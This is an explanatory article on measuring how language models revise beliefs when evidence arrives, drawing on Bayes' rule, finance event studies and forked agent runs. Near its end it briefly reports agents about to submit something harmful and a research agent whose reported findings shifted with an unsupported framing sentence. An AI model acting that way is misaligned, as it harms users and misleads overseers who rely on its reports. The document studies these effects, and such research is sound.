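# How quickly and correctly language models revise their beliefs when new evidence arrives

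## What is a belief revision, and how large should it be?

Belief revision means changing an opinion in response to relevant new information. Statisticians, psychologists and economists have long studied it in people. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents, have to revise their beliefs too, often in the middle of a task.

Diagnosing a failed computer service is a typical case of belief revision. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 754 faults in cloud software so that different models could investigate the same breakdowns. In one of them, a ticketing system stops taking payments, and the model is told only that. The obvious explanation is a fault in the payment service. The model has to look up which services payment depends on, pick out the order service and request its logs, which show the database rejecting every write because it is in read-only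 mode. A model that first blamed the payment code should now blame the database with some confidence.

Models do not always manage this. Some of the agents that Wang and colleagues observed had already retrieved a startup message naming the fault, but kept checking peripheral parts of the system. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran six open models on similar diagnoses and had a stronger model label the errors in their reasoning. One label was "failure to update belief", for keeping a claim after later evidence contradicted it. Another was anchoring, for settling too early on one explanation. Correct diagnoses were at least 15 percentage points less common where either label applied. This is a correlation, and hard cases may produce both these reasoning errors and the wrong answers. The labels also don't measure how far the model should have revised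 its belief. Measuring that requires a usable definition of belief and a standard for judging how much it should change.

### What counts as a model's belief

Philosophers disagree over whether language models believe anything. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, argue that a model trained only to predict text generally does not. A belief is defective if it is false, but the internal states of such a model are defective only if they fail to match the training text, whether or not that text is true. Further training that rewards truthful answers might make truth the standard for those states, and so turn them into beliefs. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence but find the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that the usual experimental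 techniques may fail to measure this confidence even if it exists.

Belief here means the probability or answer that a model expresses or acts on at a given moment, with no claim about inner experience. The prior is the belief just before a piece of evidence arrives, and the posterior is the belief just after. Hofweber and colleagues propose one way to measure a belief, which is to ask the model whether something is true and divide the probability it gives to "yes" replies by the total it gives to "yes" and "no" replies. If "yes" and its variants get 60%, "no" and its variants 15%, and evasions the rest, the belief is 60/75, or 80%.

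A model's belief can change during the diagnosis even though its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, stay fixed after training. The context window is the text that the model takes in before it produces its next word. It holds the task, the model's earlier steps and the results of its queries, and it grows during the diagnosis. Once the log line is in that text, the same weights process a different input and produce a different answer. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with the learning that adjusts weights during training. The revised belief lasts only as long as the log line, or some trace of it, stays in the text, so a new session without it starts with the original belief about the database.

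### Bayes' rule in odds and in decibans

Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose the model assigns a 20% probability to the database having gone read-only. It then finds a vaguer log line than the one above, which records a failed write but no reason. Such a line appears in 80% of payment outages with a read-only database and in 5% of all other payment outages (these figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is 80/5, or 16, and the prior odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying them gives odds of 4, which is a probability of 80%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such outages, 20 involve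 a read-only database, and 16 of those show the line. Of the other 80, 4 show it. So 16 of the 20 outages with the line have a read-only database.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the weight of evidence. It is usually measured in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm. Even odds are 0 decibans, a factor of two is about 3, and a factor of ten is exactly 10. In the example, the prior is −6 decibans, the log line adds 12, and the posterior is +6.

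Subtracting the log-odds before the evidence from the log-odds after it gives the weight that the reasoner in effect gave to the evidence. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, computed this figure, in decibans, for each experimental result that they showed to models judging biological hypotheses. Percentage points are a poor substitute because the same 12 decibans take a belief from 1% to 14%, from 20% to 80%, or from 95% to 99.7%. A revision of under five points can therefore reflect the same weight of evidence as a revision of sixty.

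Because weights add, the order in which evidence arrives should not affect the final belief. But adding them is only valid if each weight accounts for what the reasoner already knows. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that updates by this rule, and states that an exact update requires each likelihood to take account of all the earlier evidence, or an adequate summary of it. If the payment service retries the same failed write fifty times, the fifty log lines together provide far less than the 600 decibans they would if each were independent evidence.

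### Under-reaction, over-reaction and drift

Now let other reasoners start from the same 20% and read the same line, but give it the wrong weight.

| Weight given to the log line | Decibans added | Posterior in decibans | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −6 | 20% |
| Half | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| Full (Bayes' rule) | 12 | +6 | 80% |
| One and a half times | 18 | +12 | 94% |

The reasoner who stops at 50% under-reacts, revising in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants, while the one who reaches 94% over-reacts by revising too much. The half-weight case also occurs in practice. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that people revised their opinions of an AI system's accuracy at roughly half the Bayesian rate. Psychologists call this tendency conservatism.

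Economists often describe such reasoners with a model by David Grether, which puts one exponent on the likelihood and another on the prior. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use it to make language models imitate biased decision-makers. A likelihood exponent below one produces under-reaction, and an exponent above one produces over-reaction. The exponent on the prior also matters. Someone who ignored the prior but weighted the log line correctly would go from even odds to odds of 16 and arrive at 94%, the same figure as the reasoner who inflated the evidence by half, so a single posterior isn't enough to distinguish them.

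Drift is a change in belief when no new evidence has arrived. One form is late absorption of earlier evidence. The half-weight reasoner, for example, might be at 50%, run three more queries that return nothing relevant, and end at 80%. In the other form, a reasoner already at 80% might climb to 90% over the same three queries, a rise of 3.5 decibans that no evidence supports. Late absorption can simply be further computation on evidence the reasoner already has. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed models a record of 64 coin tosses and asked how many heads to expect in future. The estimates of the three smallest models hardly followed the share of heads in the record. When one of the three first counted the heads aloud, its estimate followed the share almost one for one, although it had seen no further tosses.

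### Direction, size and speed

A model can revise a belief in the wrong direction, by the wrong amount or at the wrong speed, and getting one of these right is only weak evidence that it will get the others right.

Wang and colleagues describe how a revision can go in the wrong direction. An agent tests a connection but types the wrong port number, so the test fails. The agent takes the failure for a symptom of the outage and becomes more confident in a fault that does not exist. The table shows errors in the size of a revision. Speed is the number of steps, or minutes, between the arrival of the evidence and the revision. During an outage, an operator may spend those minutes restarting the wrong service.

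A single measurement can't separate the size of a revision from its speed. A belief that stands at 50% straight after the log line may stay there, short of 80%, or may still be rising toward it. An event study therefore lines up many cases on the moment news arrives and follows each belief for some time afterwards. Some reasoners may also revise their beliefs in jumps. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) includes, among its candidate models of human updating, a rule under which the stated belief changes only when Bayes' rule calls for a large enough change. Under this rule, a string of weak clues has no visible effect until together they call for a large enough change.

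### Why the final answer is not enough

Checking only the diagnosis doesn't distinguish the reasoner at 80% from the one at 94%, since both name the database. Errors can also cancel. Suppose a model starts at 50%, which is far too high, and gives the log line half its weight. It multiplies odds of 1 by 4 and reaches exactly 80%, the correct posterior. Its prior and its revision were both wrong, so it will probably get the wrong posterior when the next case calls for a low prior.

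In practice, models often give the right answer without enough evidence for it. GPT-5, one of eleven models that Wang and colleagues tested, named the correct fault without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one system and 29.4% on the other. The researchers reviewed 100 such investigations by hand, from GPT-5 and two other models. In 73, the agent stopped at a revealing log line without tracing it to its source, and in 22 it guessed from ambiguous observations. In only 5 did it establish the cause by a valid route that the benchmark's answer key had missed. In one investigation, a service's response time had risen from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, and the agent correctly blamed a deliberate delay in the code without ever opening the code.

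Scoring a model's probabilities catches some errors that scoring its answers misses. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where true counts as 1, false counts as 0, and lower scores are better. On a single case, an over-reaction can score better than the correct revision. If the database is read-only, 94% scores 0.003 and the correct 80% scores 0.04. But over many outages with the same log line, the hypothesis is false one time in five, and the full-weight reasoner has the best average, at 0.16, compared with 0.18 for the over-reactor, 0.25 for the under-reactor and 0.52 for the one who never moved. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, a convenient baseline when half the hypotheses are true. Igoe and colleagues balanced their set of biological hypotheses in this way. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the supported hypotheses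 above the unsupported ones fairly well, but did not score significantly better than the baseline.

But the Brier score measures only the accuracy of the final belief, so the model whose two errors cancelled gets the same 0.16 as the one that made no errors. To evaluate the revision itself, an experimenter has to measure the belief before and after the model sees the evidence.

### When Bayes' rule is a fair standard

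All of these verdicts depend on everyone agreeing on the prior of 20% and the ratio of 16. Disagreement about the prior is a limited problem. An engineer who starts at 5% should end at about 46%, not 80%, but the log line is worth 12 decibans to both engineers, so it is still fair to compare weights, though not posteriors. Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the prosecution and the court the same prior in their simulated trials.

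Disagreement about the source's reliability is more serious, because it changes the weight of the evidence. Suppose the system that collects the logs is faulty, and in one outage out of six it replays an old failed-write line whatever the real cause. The line then appears in 83% of outages with a read-only database and in 21% of the others. The likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 4, and the correct posterior is 50%. A model that stops at 50% has therefore under-reacted only if the collector is working properly.

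A single figure for reliability may not be enough either. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, show that the correct Bayesian response to a source that proposes an answer depends on which mistakes the source tends to make as well as how often it makes them. In their example, a calculator reports 137 for the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. If the calculator were right 90% of the time and half of its wrong answers to a sum like this were 137, the report would favour 137 over 127 by a factor of 18, or about 13 decibans. If only one wrong answer in a hundred were 137, the factor would be 900, or about 30 decibans.

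Before judging a model's revision too small, an experimenter must therefore establish how reliable the model had reason to think the source was. In some of their tests, Li and colleagues told the model in the prompt that a source's earlier reports had been accurate 95% of the time, or 55%. On a yes-or-no question, a report from the 95% source provides nearly 13 decibans of evidence and one from the 55% source provides less than 1, so a model that barely changes its belief in response to the 55% source has made no error.

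## How does an event study measure a reaction to news?

An event study measures how far a belief moves when news arrives by comparing the belief with what it would have been without the news. The method comes from finance, where a share price stands in for investors' shared opinion of what a company is worth. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces it to James Dolley, who in 1933 looked at 95 stock splits and found that the price rose in 57 cases and fell in 26. This count can't show whether the splits caused the rises, since many of those shares might have risen anyway. Later researchers removed the general movement of the market and separated out other news that arrived at the same time, and by the late 1960s the method had roughly its present form.

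### Expected and abnormal returns

MacKinlay's worked example uses 600 quarterly earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. The event date, day 0, is the day of the announcement. Only the unexpected part of an announcement is news, so MacKinlay compared each company's earnings with stock analysts' average forecast. Earnings more than 2.5% above the forecast counted as good news (189 cases) and earnings more than 2.5% below it as bad news (238 cases). The other 173 announcements counted as no news.

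The expected return is what the share would probably have earned without the announcement. MacKinlay estimated it from an estimation window, here 250 trading days, by fitting a line that relates the share's daily return to the return of the whole market. The estimation window ends before the event window, which runs from 20 days before the announcement to 20 days after it. If the two overlapped, part of the reaction would pass for normal behaviour. The abnormal return is then a subtraction:

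abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Suppose a share usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. If it gains 3% on a day when the market gains 1%, its abnormal return is 1.8%. Adding up the abnormal returns from the start of the event window gives the cumulative abnormal return, which shows how the reaction develops over time.

By the day before the announcement, the good-news shares had already gained 1.0% more than expected, which shows that the market had partly anticipated the news. They gained another 0.97% on day 0 and 0.25% on day 1, then moved little, bringing the total gain beyond what was expected to 2.4% by the end of the window. The day 1 gain probably came from companies that announced after the stock market had closed, which made their event dates slightly wrong, and not from slow investors.

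### The classic evidence of under-reaction

Ball and Brown (1968), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Accounting Income Numbers*, found anticipation on a much larger scale. They followed 261 firms over nine years and predicted each firm's annual income from how it had previously moved with other firms' incomes. They then tracked one dollar invested a year before the annual report, after removing market-wide movements. By the month of the report, the dollar had grown to $1.07 for firms that beat the prediction and shrunk to $0.91 for firms that fell short. Most of that movement came earlier in the year, with no unusual jump in the report month.

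But prices also kept moving in the direction of the news for a month or two afterwards. Ball and Brown cautioned that this movement was only about 1%, too small to cover the cost of trading on it, and that their way of compounding returns had a slight downward bias, which explained part of the continued fall after bad news.

Bernard and Thomas (1989), in *Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift*, made a stronger case for a delayed reaction. According to EventStudyTools' *Earnings Announcements*, a guide to such studies, they found that the tenth of firms with the best surprises outperformed the tenth with the worst by about 4.2% over the next 60 trading days. The gap was positive in 41 of 48 quarters, including 11 of the 16 in which the market fell. Risky shares should do badly when the market falls, so this counts against the explanation that investors were earning a reward for holding riskier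 shares.

This drift has since faded, at least for larger companies. UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Post-Earnings Announcement Drift a Thing?* reports that the finance researcher Charles Martineau found none after 2006 except in the smallest companies. Two papers accepted in 2025 did find drift. When Avanidhar Subrahmanyam reran the analysis behind one of them, the drift was barely statistically significant with all shares included (a t-statistic of 2.18, where 2 is the usual threshold). It was not significant (1.43) without the smallest companies, which make up only about 3% of the market's value. An average reaction can therefore depend heavily on which cases it includes, and the same will be true when a language model's reactions are averaged over tasks.

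### Prediction markets

It is hard to judge belief revision from share prices because nobody knows how far the news should have moved them. This is less of a problem with prediction markets, where a typical contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The contract's price is therefore roughly the probability that traders assign to the event.

One such market covered whether Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would come out before the end of 2025. On 27 June 2025 Musk announced that it would appear just after 4 July. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the market's probability jumped to between 95% and 99%. The market paid out on 22 July. The probability clearly moved in the right direction, but one event can't show whether it moved by the right amount. The odds at 99% are about five times the odds at 95%, a difference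 of about 7 decibans, and the release of Grok 4 is consistent with either figure.

Judging the size of a reaction requires many events and an independent estimate of the right probability. In *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, Angelini and De Angelis (2026) followed live contracts on 1,438 professional basketball games on the exchange Kalshi, minute by minute, and matched them to a record of every score, foul and turnover. They used other games to estimate how likely a team was to win given the score, the time left and the price before the game. This estimate didn't use the live price.

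On average, prices moved in the right direction. A three-point shot raised the scoring team's price by an average of 3.7 percentage points, and an opponent's lowered it by about the same amount. But when the benchmark rose by 10 points in a minute, the price rose by only 6.4 points in the same minute. The shortfall was larger in thinly traded markets and in the tense closing stages of games, when the price moved by only about 5 points for every 10-point move in the benchmark.

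A slope below one can arise without under-reaction. If the benchmark contains random errors, traders who rightly ignore its spurious movements will appear sluggish. The benchmark was also no more accurate than the market, since both had a Brier score of 0.164. Angelini and De Angelis therefore checked whether the shortfall predicted later price movements. A 10-point shortfall preceded a further rise of about 2 points over the next five minutes, as one would expect if traders were catching up. Subtracting later changes in the benchmark raised the figure to 4.6 points, but this is weaker evidence because a benchmark that is too high by chance will tend to fall back, which alone would produce a positive figure.

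A small reaction can also mean that the news was old. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) studied Kalshi markets on the next day's temperature in seven American cities. In Chicago, when the leading public forecast changed by 1°F, the market moved by about 0.01°F in the 45 minutes before publication and by less than that afterwards. The market was already more accurate than the forecast, which was slowly moving toward the market's price. Treating the forecast as new evidence would therefore make the market wrongly appear to under-react severely.

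### An event study of a language model

With a language model, an experimenter can save the state of a task and run it twice, once with the news and once without. In the failed payment service example, the model assigns a 20% probability to a read-only database. The vague log line that records a failed write provides 12 decibans of evidence for it, so the correct posterior is 80%. The study has four steps.

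1. Run the diagnosis to a chosen point and save everything that affects what happens next, including the text in the context window and the state of the test system.
2. Fork the run into two copies. Insert the log line into one. At the same place in the other, insert a placebo event, a message of similar form and length that carries no relevant information. A routine entry about clock synchronisation would do, provided it is equally common whatever has caused the outage.
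3. Let both copies continue. After each later step, duplicate each of them, ask the duplicate how probable a read-only database is, and discard the duplicate. The question and its answer never enter the run itself.
4. Repeat this with many diagnoses, and several times with each, because a model's output usually varies by chance. Number the steps from the insertion, so that step 1 is the first reading after the log line in every case, and average across cases. Finance researchers call this numbering event time.

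Restoring a saved state is practical even for agents that operate a computer. *SEAM* (2026) replayed an agent's recorded actions on a fresh machine until it reached the same screen with the same history. The web address matched the recording at every step of all 3,094 replays.

The measurements are easiest in decibans, so let *B* be ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds that the model states. The abnormal revision is the change in belief in the copy with the evidence minus the change in the copy with the placebo. Both copies start from the same belief, so it reduces to the difference between them at each step *k*:

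abnormal revision at step *k* = *B*(evidence copy, *k*) − *B*(placebo copy, *k*)

If the evidence copy has reached 50% and the placebo copy is still at 20%, the abnormal revision is 6 decibans. If the placebo copy has also risen by 1 deciban, to about 24%, the abnormal revision is 5 decibans.

The reaction share is the abnormal revision divided by the warranted weight of evidence. A share of 0.5 means the model has moved half as far as it should have, and a share of 1 means it has moved exactly as far as it should have. The half-life is the number of steps until the abnormal revision first reaches half of its own final level, so it measures the speed of the reaction separately from its size. Overshoot is how far the reaction share rises above 1 at its peak. Late drift is the change in the abnormal revision from an early step to the end of the window, a period in which neither copy receives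 anything new.

Here are three invented responses to the log line, with the placebo copy at 20% in all three. Each entry gives the stated probability, then the reaction share.

| Steps after the log line | Stops short | Slow | Overshoots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% (0.5) | 28% (0.17) | 94% (1.5) |
| 3 | 50% (0.5) | 50% (0.5) | 89% (1.25) |
| 5 | 50% (0.5) | 67% (0.75) | 80% (1) |
| 10 | 50% (0.5) | 80% (1) | 80% (1) |

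On a graph of reaction share against steps, the model that stops short jumps to 0.5 and stays there, the slow model rises gradually and levels off at 1, and the model that overshoots jumps to 1.5 and then falls to 1. A single reading at step 3 would show no difference between the first two. Yet the model that stops short has a half-life of one step and never gets beyond half the correct revision, while the slow model has a half-life of three steps and eventually completes it. The slow model's late drift from step 3 to step 10 is +6 decibans, which is late absorption of the log line. If it had continued to 94%, the evidence would not have supported the last 6 decibans of its movement.

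### Two complications in following a belief over time

The copies may collect different evidence after they diverge. The copy that has read the log line will probably inspect the database next, and what it finds there may justify a belief well above 80%. Its later revisions then combine a delayed reaction to the line with correct reactions to the new findings. To isolate the delayed reaction, the experimenter can give both copies the same irrelevant results for the next few steps. If the copies choose their own queries, the abnormal revision measures the total effect of the log line, including the effect of everything it led the model to look up, and 12 decibans is no longer the right benchmark.

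Averages can also make sudden revisions look gradual. Suppose ten runs each jump from 20% to 80%, one at step 1, one at step 2, and so on. Their average rises steadily over the ten steps, although each run jumped all at once. Ball and Brown made the same point about their own graph, in which the market seemed to learn about a firm's income steadily over the year, while other evidence suggested that individual share prices reacted to news rapidly. A study of models should therefore report how the half-lives of individual runs vary, as well as the average path.

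Averaging reaction shares directly causes a different problem when the evidence is weak. If a log line is worth 1 deciban and chance can move the stated belief by up to 2 decibans either way, a model that reacts correctly can get a share anywhere from −1 to 3. A safer method is to plot abnormal revision against warranted weight for all items and take the slope. Angelini and De Angelis got 0.64 this way, though they worked in percentage points.

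### What forking adds

In finance, the expected return is always an estimate, because nobody can observe what a company's shares would have done on the same day without the announcement. With a language model, we can observe the counterfactual by running a placebo copy that has the same history but doesn't receive the evidence. This requires no estimation window or model of normal behaviour, and no other news from the same day can affect the result unnoticed.

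*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) defines a "counterfactual fork" as a frozen state with one factor changed, and warns that a fork alone doesn't establish cause and effect. The researcher still has to repeat the fork, control for chance and consider what else might differ between the copies. A single pair of runs could end up far apart merely because one happened to open a different file.

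The fork also doesn't show how far the belief should have moved. In the payment example, the 12 decibans come from known frequencies. Without those, a researcher needs another standard, and a poor one leads to false diagnoses. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) used language models to judge whether share prices had moved too little on a piece of news. In 5,021 cases that the models classed as under-reactions, the price had moved against the news on the day. It never caught up with the models' valuation, and twenty days later it was still more than one typical daily move on the wrong side, so these cases were more likely the models' mistakes than real under-reactions.

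### Threats to the measurement

Asking a model about a belief can change the belief. *SEAM* tested this with agents that were about to submit something harmful, by forking the run at the final page. One copy continued as normal, while the other first had to answer whether to submit or stop. When the incriminating fact was on that page, the question cut harmful submissions by 17 to 27 percentage points. When the agent had read the fact several steps earlier, in an email, the question made almost no difference. Because the effect depends on where the evidence appears, subtracting a constant can't correct for it. Repeated questions in the same run would be worse, because each answer stays in the context window and may anchor later ones. Discarding each questioned copy after it answers avoids both problems.

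The position of the evidence in the text also matters, because a model may give extra weight to whatever it read last. As the run continues, the log line moves further back, so a reaction that seems to fade may reflect this distance rather than the model reconsidering the evidence. Li and colleagues partly controlled for position in their coin experiments by putting new tosses in the same place, just before a line that closed the record, and by writing the same numbers of heads and tails in several different orders. In an agent's run, the experimenter can also vary how many irrelevant steps separate the evidence from the measurement.

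The arrival of a message may affect a model regardless of what the message contains. In *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), researchers interrupted language models as they generated text and had the results scored for coherence. Uninterrupted text scored 4.4 on average, text with a change of subject scored 6.3, and text with only a paragraph break scored 6.0. Comparing the change of subject with no interruption would have attributed to the new subject an improvement that mostly came from being interrupted. This is why the second copy receives a placebo instead of no message. A third copy that receives no message would show how large the effect of interruption is.

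A model can also react to the format of the evidence. Li and colleagues presented the same sixteen new tosses either as a separate, labelled set of observations or as a continuation of the original record. Any difference in the model's response would be a reaction to layout. For the same reason, the placebo in the payment example must look as much like a log line as the evidence does.

If a source's reliability is in doubt, there may be no correct reaction to compare the measured one with. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents analysed the same financial data with one sentence changed. When told that prior research indicated a genuine signal, the agent built on Anthropic's Opus reported one in 61% of cases. When told that success was very unlikely, it reported one in 32%. The data did not justify this difference, but the sentence was itself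 a kind of evidence. Because it named no study and gave no indication of reliability, nobody can say how much of the 29-point difference was over-reaction.

Errors that occur in clusters make results look more certain than they are. MacKinlay warns that the usual calculations fail when the event windows of different companies overlap, since the same market conditions affect them all. Angelini and De Angelis had over 400,000 minute-by-minute observations but calculated their uncertainty by game, because minutes within a game are related and the two teams' contracts are near mirror images. Forks from the same diagnosis are related in the same way. If there are *n* forks in total, *m* from each diagnosis, and their results have a correlation of *r* within a diagnosis, they are worth about

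*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent observations. With ten forks from each of ten diagnoses and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 forks are worth about 18.

Finally, the experimenter must fix the event date without looking at the outcome. A dispute about scientists who use language models shows why. One study dated each scientist's adoption to the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts, and found that output rose afterwards. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026), replaced the detector's flags with ones unrelated to adoption, such as random flags, and found a similar rise. A scientist can only be flagged in a month with a paper, so the event dates fall in productive months. The reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), argues that this placebo test is biased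 toward the real effect, and reports that the association survives in designs without the timing problem.

The equivalent mistake with models would be to date the news to the step where the model first mentions the log line. That would leave out runs in which the model never noticed the line, and would make reactions in the remaining runs seem faster than they were. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) deliberately forks a model's reasoning where its belief moved most. This makes sense for training, but a sample of events chosen this way would greatly exaggerate the typical reaction.

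### Which experiments use this design?

No published experiment appears to apply the full event-study method to a language model's beliefs. Some event studies use language models, but as tools for studying markets. In *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026), for instance, a model only labels the news stories, and the study measures investors' beliefs.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to an event study of a model's own revisions, in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a small text maze where it had to collect a key and unlock a door. They cut off its reasoning at 240 points and, at each one, tried adding a sentence that said its second-choice move was correct, one that supported its current choice, and a neutral one. After each addition, they forced the model to pick a move.

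The contrary sentence made the model switch to the suggested move every time when the move it would eventually have made had a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or more. The neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases, and a study without a placebo would have counted those changes as reactions to evidence.

So this experiment has identical starting points, a placebo and a forced reading that doesn't disturb the original run. It lacks a path, because Okcu and colleagues read the model's preference only right after the sentence. It also has no warranted size, because the sentence was a bare assertion placed within the model's own reasoning, where the model might take it for a conclusion it had already reached. A 100% switching rate could be gross over-reaction, or it could be what happens when a model continues a text that has just stated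 the answer.

Other experiments each use part of the event-study design. *Ask WhAI* (2025) comes closest to following beliefs over time. It pauses a simulation of medical specialists after each encounter to query their beliefs, and can replay the case with contrary documents or new laboratory results. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026), a model infers something from a remark, then reads a second remark that cancels the inference, strengthens it or leaves it unchanged. A second remark that leaves the inference unchanged works as a placebo, but the experiment covers only one step.

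*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) combines a placebo with repeated readings, though only in a case study of one word. Researchers gave a model invented evidence that treated a toaster as a medical intervention. As a placebo, they used random sentences of similar length from real trials. They read the model's internal representation of "toaster" at each mention. After about six mentions, the model consistently represented it as a real intervention, while the random sentences had no such effect. This gives a rough speed for the change in the representation, but the representation may differ from the probability the model would state.

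Two experiments control the size of the news. *Bridging Expectation Signals* (2026) gave simulated householders and chief executives an expected growth rate of 3%, then shocks of exactly 5% in personal income or national output, so that reactions to different kinds of news could be compared. But equal shocks are not necessarily equal evidence, since a change in one's own income may be a poor guide to the national economy. The coin tosses used by Li and colleagues control the strength of the evidence better, because probability theory gives the weight of every toss once the coin's possible biases and their prior probabilities are specified.

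## How can a model's belief be read, and how firmly is it held?

An event study needs a reading of the model's belief at every step, and researchers have four ways to get one. In the failed payment service example, they could ask the model how probable it is that the database is read-only. They could ask whether the database is read-only and look up the probability the model assigns to "yes" as its next word. They could have a second model read the diagnosis so far and rate how strongly it favours the database as the cause, or they could watch whether the agent restarts the database. These readings can disagree. Even when they agree, the model may react differently to new evidence in two runs with the same belief, because it holds the belief more firmly in one of them.

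### Stated probabilities

Researchers can ask any model to state a probability, and strong models give informative answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked sixteen separate questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision. They tested whether one hidden number per case, the degree of belief, could account for all sixteen answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, but for weak models it had much less.

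Still, a model's stated probability can leave out some of what the model has learned. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a disease and, in a separate session, for a diagnosis. In all sixteen combinations of model and medical task, the diagnosis helped to predict who was ill even when the probability was already known, so the probability had not captured everything the model had learned about the patient. On average, adding the diagnosis cut the prediction error by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, a fairly small model, and by 5% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, concluded from tests in which models could decline to answer that a stated probability may also reflect how committed a model is to its answer more than how likely the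 answer is to be right.

The probability a model states also depends on the reasoning it happened to produce beforehand. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This is one more reason for an event study to repeat each fork.

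### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before choosing one. An experimenter with access to these probabilities can use them to estimate the model's belief without having it produce a number. But the probability that the model writes a statement may differ from the probability that the statement is true.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. On some of their tasks, the model favoured its top token over the runner-up by more than a million to one, or about 60 decibans, whereas odds of 70 to 30 are less than 4 decibans. Training models to follow instructions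 seems to widen the gap between the requested and actual distributions. In OLMo-2, an open model with a public training history, the gap grew at every stage of that training.

A model's token probabilities can favour a different answer from the one it states. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3.3-70B the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff, with separate figures for surgical wards. When a multiple-choice question asked how likely an employee called Sam was to have anxiety, the model assigned 99.96% probability to the correct option, 11%. When it completed a reply to a user about Sam's condition, its token probabilities favoured anxiety, although later in the same reply it calculated the chance of burnout as nearly 15%, which is higher than the 11% for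 anxiety.

If the model reasons before it answers, the timing of the reading matters too. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that the probability of the first token doesn't measure the probability of the answer the model eventually reaches. Studies also disagree about whether token probabilities or the probabilities the model states are more accurate. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites this disagreement and shows that which is more accurate can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same.

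### A second model's rating

A second model can rate the belief expressed in text that contains no number, such as an agent's notes. *Martingale Score* (He and Shirado, 2025) used such ratings for tasks including value-laden questions and reviews of academic papers.

The rater's own beliefs can distort the rating. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models gave the same expression of probability a higher number when they believed the statement it described. In the payment example, a rater that already suspects the database will probably overestimate the agent's confidence when it reads "this may be the database". If the rater has also seen the log line, the measured change in the agent's belief could partly be a change in the rater's.

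A model can also form a belief before stating it in the text. In their maze experiment, Okcu and colleagues repeatedly cut off the model's reasoning and forced it to choose a move. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model explicitly stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had settled a median of 523 tokens earlier. A rater relying on the text would therefore have concluded that the model decided later than it did.

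### Actions

The agent's actions do the good or harm during an outage, but an action shows only whether the agent's belief is above or below a threshold. A restart, like the final diagnosis, looks the same whether the agent is 80% or 94% confident.

Varying the threshold gives a finer reading. Smolin and Wilder told models to act only above a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 33%. A model that acts at the 20% threshold but not at 33% should have a belief between the two. They also expressed each threshold as a bet and as how much worse one kind of error is than the other. For example, a threshold of 33% is equivalent to a bet that wins two points or loses one. The strongest model behaved almost the same way under all three versions, while weaker models often needed a higher belief before they would bet.

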